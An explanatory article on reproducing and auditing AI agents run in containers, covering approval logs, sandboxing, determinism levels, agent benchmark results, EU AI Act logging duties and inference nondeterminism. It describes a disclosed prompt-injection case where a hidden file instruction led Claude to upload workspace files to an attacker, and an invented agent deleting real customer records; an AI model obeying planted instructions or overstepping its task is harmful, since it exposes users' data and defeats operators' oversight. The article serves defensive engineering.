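# Reproducing the behaviour of AI agents that run in containers

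## Agents, containers and approval logs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a file. Surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Companies use agents to write and test code, maintain servers and databases, and run scientific computations. Because an agent can change things outside the conversation, its operator (the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does) usually wants limits on what it can reach and a record of what it did. A container is an isolated environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach. An approval log records only which requested actions somebody allowed or refused, and when.

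Reproducing an agent's behaviour means obtaining it again under conditions that the operator can state, or at least establishing how often it occurs under them. Engineers expect to be able to do this with most ordinary programs, because a program that fails on a given input will usually fail on it again, and they can rerun it until the fault is clear. Agents often do not meet this expectation, even when the operator has confined them to a container and logged every approval.

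### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their parameters, a description of the working directory and current permissions, and finally the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, typically over the network to the provider's servers. The software there converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for fragments of text, and samples new tokens from the model. The output is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command in this directory". If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle ends when the model produces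 a message with no tool call.

A small job takes only a few passes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first pass the agent runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it reads the source file and the test file. On the third it edits the source and runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fourth it produces only text, reporting the fix, and the loop stops. Larger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls.

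The model only outputs text, and the harness acts on it, which makes an approval step possible. Each request depends on everything in the prompt at that moment, including file contents, error messages and web pages that arrived many steps earlier. A sentence in a file that the agent opened on its fifth call can therefore affect what it requests on its thirtieth. In Codex, Bolin explains, each old prompt is normally an exact prefix of the new one, so the text keeps growing until it nears the model's limit and the harness replaces it with a shorter summary. A run is one execution, from first prompt to stop, and its trajectory is the ordered sequence of model outputs and tool results.

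### What a container restricts

A container gives a group of processes their own files, their own list of running programs and whatever network access the operator grants. The processes can't reach files on the host machine unless the operator mounts them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes several forms of isolation. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last for one session. Other deployments keep files between runs. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, started out in a full virtual machine, a heavier form of isolation with its own operating-system kernel.

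Containment is attractive because it works regardless of motive. If a password never enters the container, it cannot leak from there, whether through a careless user, an attacker, or a model that has found an unexpected route to its goal. Anthropic contrasts containment with supervision, in which a person watches what the agent does.

A container restricts only what runs inside it. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes covers the built-in shell tool, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside, because any failure while the machine was starting made the product unusable.

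A container does not distinguish good uses of a permitted connection from bad ones. In a case that outside researchers disclosed to Anthropic, a malicious file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's account. The upload went through Anthropic's web address, which the network rules had to allow for the product to work. The proxy checked the destination and let the traffic through. Anthropic concluded that an operator who allows a domain also allows every function reachable through it.

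Containers can also produce their own logs. According to NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox logs every file access and network call* (2026), for every outbound connection the company's OpenShell sandbox records the destination host, the port, the program that made the call and whether it was allowed or denied. These logs describe the traffic well, but they don't record what led the agent to open the connection.

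### The approval step

Every action passes through the harness, so the harness can pause before executing one. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when the model requests a tool, the harness checks rules that forbid actions, then the general permission mode, then rules that allow actions. If none of these decides the request, the harness passes the tool's name and input to a function supplied by the operator and waits for a response, indefinitely if necessary. The approver can allow the request, allow it with altered input, or refuse it and give a reason. The approver can also allow it and store a rule so that matching requests skip the prompt in future. After a refusal, the model receives the refusal message instead of a result and may try something else.

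*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) states the general principle that a system should treat a model's outputs as proposals rather than commands, and that the component enforcing the rules should behave deterministically even though the model does not.

Containers and approvals complement each other. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex has a sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when it must ask for approval. An operator can have Codex ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never ask. The operator can also send eligible requests to a second agent for review. The approver in a log may therefore be a person, a stored rule or another model.

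### An invented example: migrate.py

In an invented example, a company that sells subscriptions keeps its customer records in a database, and its operations team runs a maintenance agent in a container. The agent's task is to apply a pending change to the layout of the customer table and remove leftover test accounts. Network rules let the container connect only to a package index, the company's code repository, its internal wiki and the database. The agent may read pages and edit files in its working folder without approval. It needs approval, from a person or a stored rule, to install software, connect to the database or send code to the repository.

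The agent makes 40 tool calls before it stops. Six of them need approval, and the approval log has six lines:

```
   time      command                          approver         decision
1  09:14:06  pip install -r requirements.txt  rule: installs   allowed
2  09:17:52  pg_dump --schema-only crm        R. Mehta         allowed
3  09:26:30  git push origin main             R. Mehta         refused
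4  09:27:15  git push origin maintenance      R. Mehta         allowed
5  09:41:08  python migrate.py                R. Mehta         allowed
6  09:44:40  python check_schema.py           R. Mehta         allowed
```

The command on line 5 was the 31st tool call. The agent had written migrate.py earlier in the run, after reading a page on the wiki. The script changes the table as the task required, but it also deletes 1,200 rows that belong to real customers.

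The log records the exact command and the second at which R. Mehta allowed it, and shows that Mehta, not a rule, made the decision. Mehta had refused a push to the main branch a quarter of an hour earlier, so the approval step was working and somebody was reading at least some of the prompts. The command on line 2 copies the table definitions without their rows, so its output cannot restore the lost data.

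The log records the command "python migrate.py" but not the contents of the script, so the entry would be the same if the script deleted nothing. The agent created the file through an ordinary edit, which needed no approval, and could have edited it again afterwards. The log also does not show whether Mehta opened the file before allowing the command. Some automatic approvers examine more than the command line. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that stands in for the human approver in the company's coding agent and has to judge what a script written by the agent would do, not just the command that launches it. That may improve the decision, but a log with the same four columns would still contain no copy of the script that ran.

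The wiki page is also absent, because reading it needed no approval. The page may have given an outdated test for recognising test accounts, or someone may have planted an instruction in it, an attack known as prompt injection. The six lines would be the same in either case. Anthropic's account of containment explains that after a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains a successful, authorised call and there is no signal to find afterwards.

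The log also omits the model's version, its settings and the standing instructions that the harness placed at the start of the prompt. If the company had switched to a newer model the evening before, an investigator could not tell from the log.

The last omission is the state of the database. A script's effect depends on the rows in the table. Suppose migrate.py removes every account with no recorded login. The same command, running the same script, might remove only thirty test accounts from one copy of the table but also remove paying customers from another, where a faulty import had left the login column blank.

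OpenAI lets Codex users export logs of prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions. When security software alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by an agent, the company uses such logs internally to help work out what the user and the agent were trying to do. A provenance log also links each action to the inputs, model output, code and approval that produced it.

### How common such records are, and how closely people read the prompts

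*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects, from a list fixed on 23 March 2026. About 31% isolate execution in containers, 45% use only separate processes, 7% use a sandbox built on WebAssembly (a portable format for running code under tight restrictions), and 17% run commands directly on the host. 40% of the projects have no audit trail, 35% write basic text logs, 20% keep structured records of actions, actors and timestamps, and 5% keep records designed to expose tampering. The invented company's six-line log counts as structured on this scale, which makes it better than the records kept by roughly three quarters of the sample.

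These shares are best read as approximate. The study is a preprint by a single author, and 35% of 70 projects would be 24.5. AI agents helped to locate the evidence in each codebase. Human reviewers rechecked 15 projects and initially agreed with 94% of the coded fields. The sample leans heavily towards open-source software and gives a hobby project the same weight as a widely used one, so it is a better guide to what developers build than to what operators run.

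People accept nearly all approval prompts. Anthropic's telemetry from Claude Code, its coding agent, showed that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most prompts presumably concern routine commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive. But users reject 39% of the plans the same agent presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests much more closely than others.

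An experiment in the same post gives more direct evidence about attention. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact figure may not apply to a company's own staff, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing manual prompts with its classifier. Those caveats do less to explain the decline over a session. The planted command was also easier to recognise as dangerous than "python migrate.py" would be.

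Many approvals no longer involve a person. According to Anthropic, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had, as of June 2026, stored rules that allow an interpreter such as Python to run anything. Under such a rule, line 5 of the example would not have produced a prompt. From 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default approver for new sessions on several of its plans. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In an earlier and much smaller test, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, it let 17% through. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent's arguments and hostile text in tool results cannot influence it. Anthropic acknowledges that if an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier therefore cannot tell whether the agent got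 the job's identifier from a query or made it up.

### What an approval log establishes

Sharma and Shah write that after an incident, operators need to know what the agent did, why, and whether it was allowed. An approval log provides strong evidence about permission. In the example, it shows that the command went through the gate and that a named employee allowed it, so the agent did not act on its own authority. The company can determine who is accountable for the deletion without understanding anything about the model.

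*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for scientific computing that lets researchers run coding agents on shared clusters. Each agent runs in a container under the researcher's own identity and credentials, and the researcher must approve actions that change the state of the system. The facility can then attribute every action to a person and limit it to that person's privileges. The gateway supports five coding agents from several developers, since none of these controls depends on how a model arrives at its requests. The evidence so far comes from case studies, which show the mechanisms working as designed.

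Such a log has to be complete and stored where the agent cannot alter it. Mehta's name on line 5 shows who decided, but given the approval figures, it is weak evidence that Mehta knew what the script would do.

The company still has to decide whether to give the agent access to the database again, so it needs to know why the agent requested the command. The cause could be the wiki page, an error in the script, the wording of the task or an odd set of rows, and each would need a different fix. The company also needs to know whether the agent would request the command again if given the same task tomorrow. Even a perfect account of that morning could not show this on its own, because it would describe only one run, and the model might choose differently on the next.

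## Deciding what has to repeat

"Reproducible" has no definite meaning until the operator has said what must match and under which conditions. Suppose a company's maintenance agent deleted 1,200 customer records, and the company wants to find out whether it would do so again. It restores a copy of the database from before the incident and gives the agent the same task. The agent deletes the same 1,200 records, but it reads a different wiki page and writes a script with different variable names. An engineer who compares the two databases will report that the behaviour repeated, but one who compares the scripts line by line will report that it did not.

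*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists the conditions to state: the case, the model and the service that runs it, the prompt, the tool definitions, the software that extracts a decision from the model's answer, the stopping rule and the state of the environment. The operator should also record the settings that the harness actually sent, which may differ from those an engineer intended. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs for the Claude models showed a temperature of zero, but the requests had left out temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token.

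The operator needs to decide whether to restore the environment to its earlier state before running the agent again. If the agent queries the live database on its second attempt, a different outcome may come from the agent or from rows that customers changed overnight. Using a restored copy rules out the second explanation, but the agent can modify the copy, so the operator has to restore it before every attempt. Both approaches are reruns because they call the model again. A replay uses recorded outputs instead and is suited to different questions.

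### Six levels of agreement

An operator can ask for agreement at any of these levels, roughly from the strictest to the loosest:

- Identical tokens: the model's outputs match token for token, including its explanations and the text of any script it writes.
- Identical sequence of tool calls: the agent makes the same calls in the same order, whatever text surrounds them.
- Same set of tool calls: the same calls occur in both runs, but order and repetition don't count.
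- Same final state: both runs leave the files, databases and outside services in the same condition, by whatever route.
- Same decision: both runs end in the same verdict, such as "escalate" or "dismiss".
- Same rate: over many runs, the agent shows a given behaviour about as often as before, within a margin that the operator sets.

The order is only rough because some levels do not imply the ones below them. Identical tokens guarantee an identical sequence of calls, and an identical sequence guarantees an identical set. But the same calls can leave different final states, for example when an unchanged migrate.py runs against two copies of the customer table. The same calls can also precede different decisions. A rate describes a group of runs, so it can stay the same even if no two runs match in any other respect.

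The operator also has to say how much of each call must match. If only the tool names are compared, two database queries count as the same call even if one reads the login table and the other reads the payments table. A stricter comparison includes the arguments (the inputs the agent passes to the tool), and the strictest also includes the results. Some differences are safe to ignore, such as the order of fields in a request, while a changed account number usually matters. Final states need a similar rule, because two otherwise identical databases will differ in when they were last changed.

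### Two runs compared

In a smaller invented task, the same company asks its agent whether account 4471 is a leftover test account and has it label the account accordingly. Two runs start from the same restored database:

```
Run A
1  read_page   "test accounts"          -> no login and no payments
2  query       logins, account 4471     -> none
3  query       payments, account 4471   -> none
4  set_label   account 4471, "test"     -> done
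Decision: test account

Run B
1  query       logins, account 4471     -> none
2  read_page   "test accounts (old)"    -> no login
3  set_label   account 4471, "test"     -> done
Decision: test account
```

The two runs differ in their tokens and in their sequence of calls. Both use only read_page, query and set_label, so their sets of tool names match. The sets differ when arguments are included, because only run A looked up payments and the two runs read different wiki pages. The decision matches, and so does the final state if the operator ignores timestamps. Two runs are far too few to estimate a rate.

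The differences did no harm for account 4471. But suppose account 4472 belongs to a paying customer whose login column is blank. An agent that repeats the steps of run A will find the payments and leave the account alone, while one that repeats the steps of run B will label the customer as a test account. A test that compared only decisions on account 4471 would not have revealed this difference.

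### The financial-agent experiments

The Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), which Khatchadourian developed at IBM, applies this kind of comparison to agents that do financial work. It treats an execution as a list of triples, each holding a tool name, its arguments and its result. A recorder keeps some or all of that list, and a function φ reduces the record R to whatever the operator wants to compare, such as the set of tool names. For a case with k trials, agreement is all or nothing:

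```
U = 1  if φ(R1) = φ(R2) = ... = φ(Rk)
U = 0  otherwise
```

The reported figure is the average of U over the cases, so a score of 84% means that all trials agreed with each other on 84% of the cases, not that 84% of trials matched some reference.

Khatchadourian applied the scheme to 2,957 recorded executions from two synthetic tasks of 50 cases each. In compliance triage, the agent examines an alert about a transaction and returns "escalate", "dismiss" or "investigate". In data operations, it examines a faulty record and returns "auto-fix", "escalate" or "quarantine". Twelve combinations of model and task supplied the data, with eight trials per case for models on local machines and three for models reached over the internet. The data-operations results show how far the levels can diverge:

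| Model | Cases | Trials per case | Same decision | Same set of tool names | Same sequence of tool names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50 | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50 | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 3 | 94% | 76% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25 | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of cases and its sequence of tools on only 26%. The table does not rank the models fairly, because they ran with different settings and different numbers of trials. Unanimity is less likely over more trials, so an agent that gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 will be unanimous 73% of the time over three trials and about 43% over eight.

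Compliance triage also produced mismatches in the other direction. GPT-OSS repeated its tool sequence on 92% of cases and its decision on 86%, and on three cases the decision changed while the tool sequence stayed the same. Checking only the tool calls would therefore miss some changed decisions.

In a data-operations case involving a trade with a negative price, Sonnet 4 returned "quarantine" in all three trials but called the tool that refers a case to a human only in the first. In a real deployment, a person might have heard about the problem in only one run out of three, which matters if the operator relies on such referrals. The three "quarantine" labels also may not all be the model's own decisions. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, which for this task was "quarantine", and the logs don't record which labels came from the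 model.

### Why matching decisions can hide different evidence

A decision in these tasks has only three possible values, but an agent can reach it by a very large number of paths, so runs that consult different evidence will often reach the same decision. Comparing only the names of the tools used misses some of the differences between runs, and the older logs did not consistently keep the tools' arguments and results.

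In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) reran the 100 cases with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and recorded everything. Each model attempted every case three times on 23 July 2026. Of the 600 executions, 570 belonged to cases with three valid records. Agreement was measured as the share of trials that matched the most common result for their case. This is more lenient than requiring unanimity, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table above. Agreement on decisions was 95.1% for Terra and 94.2% for Sonnet 5. Agreement on the sequence of tool names was 69.4% and 66.9%, and it fell to 51.5% and 45.0% when arguments and results were included.

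In one data-operations case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three trials and escalated each time. One of the tools searches a history of earlier fixes. The agent's search phrase found nothing in the first trial, but a slightly different phrase in the second and third found an entry describing 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. If the entry had instead recorded 50 successful automatic fixes, the agent might well have decided differently in those two trials than in the first.

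Exact matching counts even trivial differences, so agreement of about 50% on full paths does not mean that half of the runs used different evidence. In the same case, the agent wrote a different explanation to the human reviewer each time, which alone would have made the three paths unequal. Khatchadourian treats the gap between decisions and paths as a sign of where to look, not as an error rate. The cases are synthetic, and no independent expert judged which differences would have mattered financially.

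Trials can also reach the same decision but leave different final states. An older Qwen model returned "auto-fix" in all eight trials of another case, but called the tool that applies the fix in only seven. In the eighth, it stopped after checking the proposed fix, which would have left the record broken. An operator who compared only decisions would have counted all eight trials as identical successes.

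Khatchadourian gave two small local models a task in which every case required the same four lookups. For every case with valid records, the decisions, final text, arguments and results were identical across all eight trials. Narrowing what an agent may choose can be a practical way to get strict agreement, though the agent loses some useful flexibility.

All of these scores depend on complete records. In a further test, Khatchadourian took 48 executions that agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from every record. Agreement stayed perfect, even when every call was deleted, because the damaged records still matched one another. A check for required tools detected the loss in 24 of the 48 records, and a comparison with a second log, written as each tool finished, detected it in all 48.

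### Rates instead of matches

When an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, the operator can ask how often it does something and whether changing the conditions alters that frequency. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, treats each run as one draw from a distribution. Six models each answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections ten times under each of ten conditions, for 3,000 runs in all. The conditions differed only in the agent's memory of the user. For a given question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles in shuffled order, one of which contained misinformation or a conspiracy theory.

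With no memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 12 of 50 answers (24%). When a short memory described the user as distrusting mainstream media and working on a theory about the integrity of the election, it cited the article in 27 of 50 (54%). A single run could not have revealed this increase, because under both conditions the agent cited the article in some runs and not in others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no detectable change, and the three OpenAI models never cited the misleading articles.

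The experiment also shows how easily an operator can leave out a condition that matters. Someone who recorded the model, the question and the search results but not the memory would have concluded that both sets of runs had the same conditions.

### Consistent, correct and safe

An agent that makes the same mistake on every run is reproducible. If the maintenance agent deletes the same 1,200 customer records in each of twenty reruns, the company has learned that the fault is stable. This makes the fault easier to find but is no reason to trust the agent.

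In the compliance experiment, a version of IBM's Granite model that produced only text made the same decision in all eight trials of each of the 50 cases. It never called a tool to check a sanctions list or look up a customer, so its paths were all empty and also matched perfectly. In separate tests for *DFAH-Bench*, models had to permit or refuse banking actions, and some of the verdicts they repeated conflicted with the rule written for the case.

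Measures of success don't measure whether runs agree, and they can mislead if it is unclear whether one attempt or every attempt must succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. At p = 0.9 and k = 3, these are 99.9% and 72.9%. A developer who can pick the best of three drafts may reasonably care about the first figure, but an operator whose agent acts on a live database each time needs the second.

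For safety, the operator must also decide which failures are tolerable. An agent may complete its task correctly in every run and still copy a password into a log file. Comparing decisions would miss this, and comparing final states might too, unless the operator included the log file. But several paths may be acceptable, and an operator who insists on a single one may reject good behaviour.

### What four decisions require

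The level to ask for depends on what the operator is about to decide:

| Operator's decision | What has to match | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an incident | The account must match the original run: its calls, arguments, results and final state. No new run has to match it. | A provenance log of that run, copies of the files and scripts involved, and the starting state of the data |
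| Accepting a new model version | Decisions and final states on a fixed set of cases, and the rates of known unwanted behaviours | Repeated reruns of the old and new versions under the same conditions, a check for correctness, and a review of cases where the path changed |
| Removing an approval step | The rate of harmful actions, which must stay below a limit set in advance | Many runs without the step in a disposable copy of the environment, including runs with misleading or hostile inputs |
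| Answering an auditor | The record must match what happened in the run that the auditor asks about | Complete logs that the agent cannot alter, linked to the model version and to the people who approved actions |

Explaining an incident requires the least repetition but the most complete record. If the company has the wiki page, the script and the rows as they stood at 09:41, it can establish how the deletion happened even if the agent never does it again. Estimating how likely the agent is to do it again requires measuring how often it does so across repeated runs.

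When the company moves to a new model version, it needs to know whether the outcomes are still right and whether the agent has stopped consulting something it ought to consult. Identical tokens would be the wrong test, because a new model will almost certainly phrase things differently and may find a better path. Reviewers can start with the cases where the path changed.

Removing an approval step is the hardest of the four to support with existing logs, because the approvals affected what happened in the logged runs. Without the step, the push that R. Mehta refused would have gone through, and everything after it might have gone differently. Since the logs cannot show what the agent does when nobody can refuse, the company has to run it without the step, somewhere it can do no damage, enough times to detect a rare failure.

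### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk. The classification depends on what a system is used for: remote biometric identification is high-risk, for example, while maintaining a subscription database probably isn't. These rules don't require operators of other systems to keep logs, though contracts or other laws may.

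*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that their operation is traceable. The logs must capture events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. For remote biometric identification, the logs must at least record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

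Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it into service under their own name, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. They must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

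Article 26 applies to deployers, the act's term for those who use a system under their own authority, which will usually include an agent's operator. Deployers must monitor the system's operation and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the duty to keep logs, here too, covers only those under the deployer's control. An operator who rents a model over the internet may therefore have no duty to keep records that exist only on the provider's servers, even if an investigation would need them. A company that builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name may be both provider and deployer.

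None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the three articles from 2 August 2026 without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. For most systems already on the market by the relevant date, the duties begin only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

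Articles 12, 19 and 26 require traceability, not repeatability. An agent's runs don't have to match, but its logs must show what happened in each one, even if every run is identical. How detailed the logs must be is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. On that interpretation, which is not a legal ruling, Mehta's name and the word "allowed" would be too little.

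The word "reproducible" does appear in a different part of the amended act. From 2 December 2026, the act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems without adequate safeguards whose design makes such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The act sets no threshold for how often the output must recur. It seems closest to the rate level, since a regulator would presumably care whether users can obtain such images again, not whether two images are identical.

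The EU also has a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Its commitments on reproducible evaluations therefore concern how a developer tests its model and do not oblige an operator to show that its own agent would act the same way twice. The EU's amending regulation describes such codes as having limited legal effect. Following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the act, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

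## Why a model answers the same request differently

Two runs of an agent can diverge because the model service responds differently to the same request, even before any file or tool has changed. The software that generates text deliberately picks tokens partly at random. Some services let an operator switch this randomness off, but the same request may still produce different text because of rounding and other users' requests on the same server.

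### Sampling and temperature

To choose each new token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the highest scores. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, then:

```
probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)
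```

Suppose a maintenance agent is about to name the next script it will run, and only three tokens are in contention:

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| migrate | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| check | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| test | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. At T = 1, the agent would name something other than "migrate" about one time in three, given the same prompt.

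Lowering the temperature can make an agent solve fewer tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the coding model DeepSWE-preview, run in a simple harness, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and 0.

Random draws can be repeatable too, because the software takes them from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. On a busy server, each request needs its own generator, or the numbers it receives will depend on the other requests being served. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source inference engine (a program that runs a model and serves requests to it), derives the random numbers from a seed attached to each request.

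Fixing the seed makes the software draw the same random numbers each time, but the probabilities can still change. In the example at T = 1, the software selects "migrate" if its random number, between 0 and 1, is below 0.665. A draw of 0.664 would select "migrate", but if the probability fell to 0.663, the same draw would select "check".

### Why the order of addition matters

Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of every addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with three decimal digits, in which 1230 plus 23.4 is 1253.4 but gets rounded to 1250. Because each addition can lose digits, the total can depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

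Take the numbers 1000, 4, 4 and 4, again with three digits:

```
One after another            In two halves
1000 + 4 = 1004 -> 1000      1000 + 4 = 1004 -> 1000
1000 + 4 = 1004 -> 1000         4 + 4 = 8
1000 + 4 = 1004 -> 1000      1000 + 8 = 1008 -> 1010
```

The exact total is 1012. Adding one number at a time loses every 4, while adding in halves lets two of them combine into a number large enough not to be rounded away. Real hardware keeps more digits, but rounding can still make the total depend on the order. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A model adds thousands of products for each of the many intermediate values it computes, so the order can matter in many places.

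### How other requests change the order

A server that handled one request at a time would leave most of its graphics processor (GPU) idle, so it processes many users' requests together, in a batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, use a four-number sum like the one above to show how the batch affects the arithmetic. The whole chain runs as follows:

1. The server admits new requests and removes finished ones between tokens, so the size of the batch keeps changing.
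2. The GPU does its arithmetic with small programs called kernels, and the software divides their work according to the size of the batch. If there is one row of four numbers and there are two processing units, each unit adds half the row. If there are four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds the numbers one after another.
3. The row 1000, 4, 4, 4 therefore adds up to 1010 in a batch of one and to 1000 in a batch of four.
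4. Such differences, normally confined to the last digits, pass through the model's layers into the logits. If the two leading tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other one.
5. The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes every later token from the altered text.

Near-ties between words do occur. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of the same question diverging. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

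A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same answers twice, but an individual user controls only one of those requests, so the output that user sees varies with the server's load. This happens on other kinds of processor as well as GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab found that GPU parallelism, a common explanation, is mostly not the cause in language models. According to that explanation, the GPU's processing units finish in an unpredictable order and their results are added in that order. But repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave the same bits every time, and the kernels that models use to generate text normally avoid operations whose order depends on which unit finishes first.

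Server load can affect more than batch size. A server may process a long prompt in one piece or in several. It may also store intermediate results for text it has already processed in a KV cache, and discard them when memory runs short. This matters for agents because each request in the loop repeats nearly all of the previous one. On a quiet server, the agent's 30th request may reuse cached results for the whole earlier prompt, while a busy server may have to recompute them, adding the numbers in a different order.

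### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, for 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The temperature was 0 and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 must have split further after that, since the other eight could account for at most eight of the 80 versions.

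The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which give a request the same numerical result whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers came out identical. The model, prompt and settings stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the original kernels caused the variation. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 doesn't show how much answers to other requests vary.

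Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to divide the work the same way for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, is harder. A standard kernel chooses the number of pieces that will keep the GPU busy at that moment, so it might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces at, for example, 256 tokens, so it always splits those 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

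In a separate speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in the normal mode. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, which is still about 62% longer than the normal mode.

### What inference engines offer, and at what cost

The two main open-source engines, SGLang and vLLM, now have a deterministic mode that an operator can switch on with one setting. LMSYS released SGLang's in September 2025, initially only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. vLLM's mode is still in beta, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware, whereas an earlier release required NVIDIA's H or B series. Its tested models include large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

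Estimates of how much batch-invariant mode slows a model differ widely. LMSYS measured an average 34% increase in running time for Qwen3-8B at launch and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM's mode in 2026 on three much larger models and found that it reduced throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, by up to 74%. On 300 requests modelled on real traffic, the standard mode finished in 37 seconds and the batch-invariant mode in about 124. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its kernels add a delay of only about 1.8% on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs.

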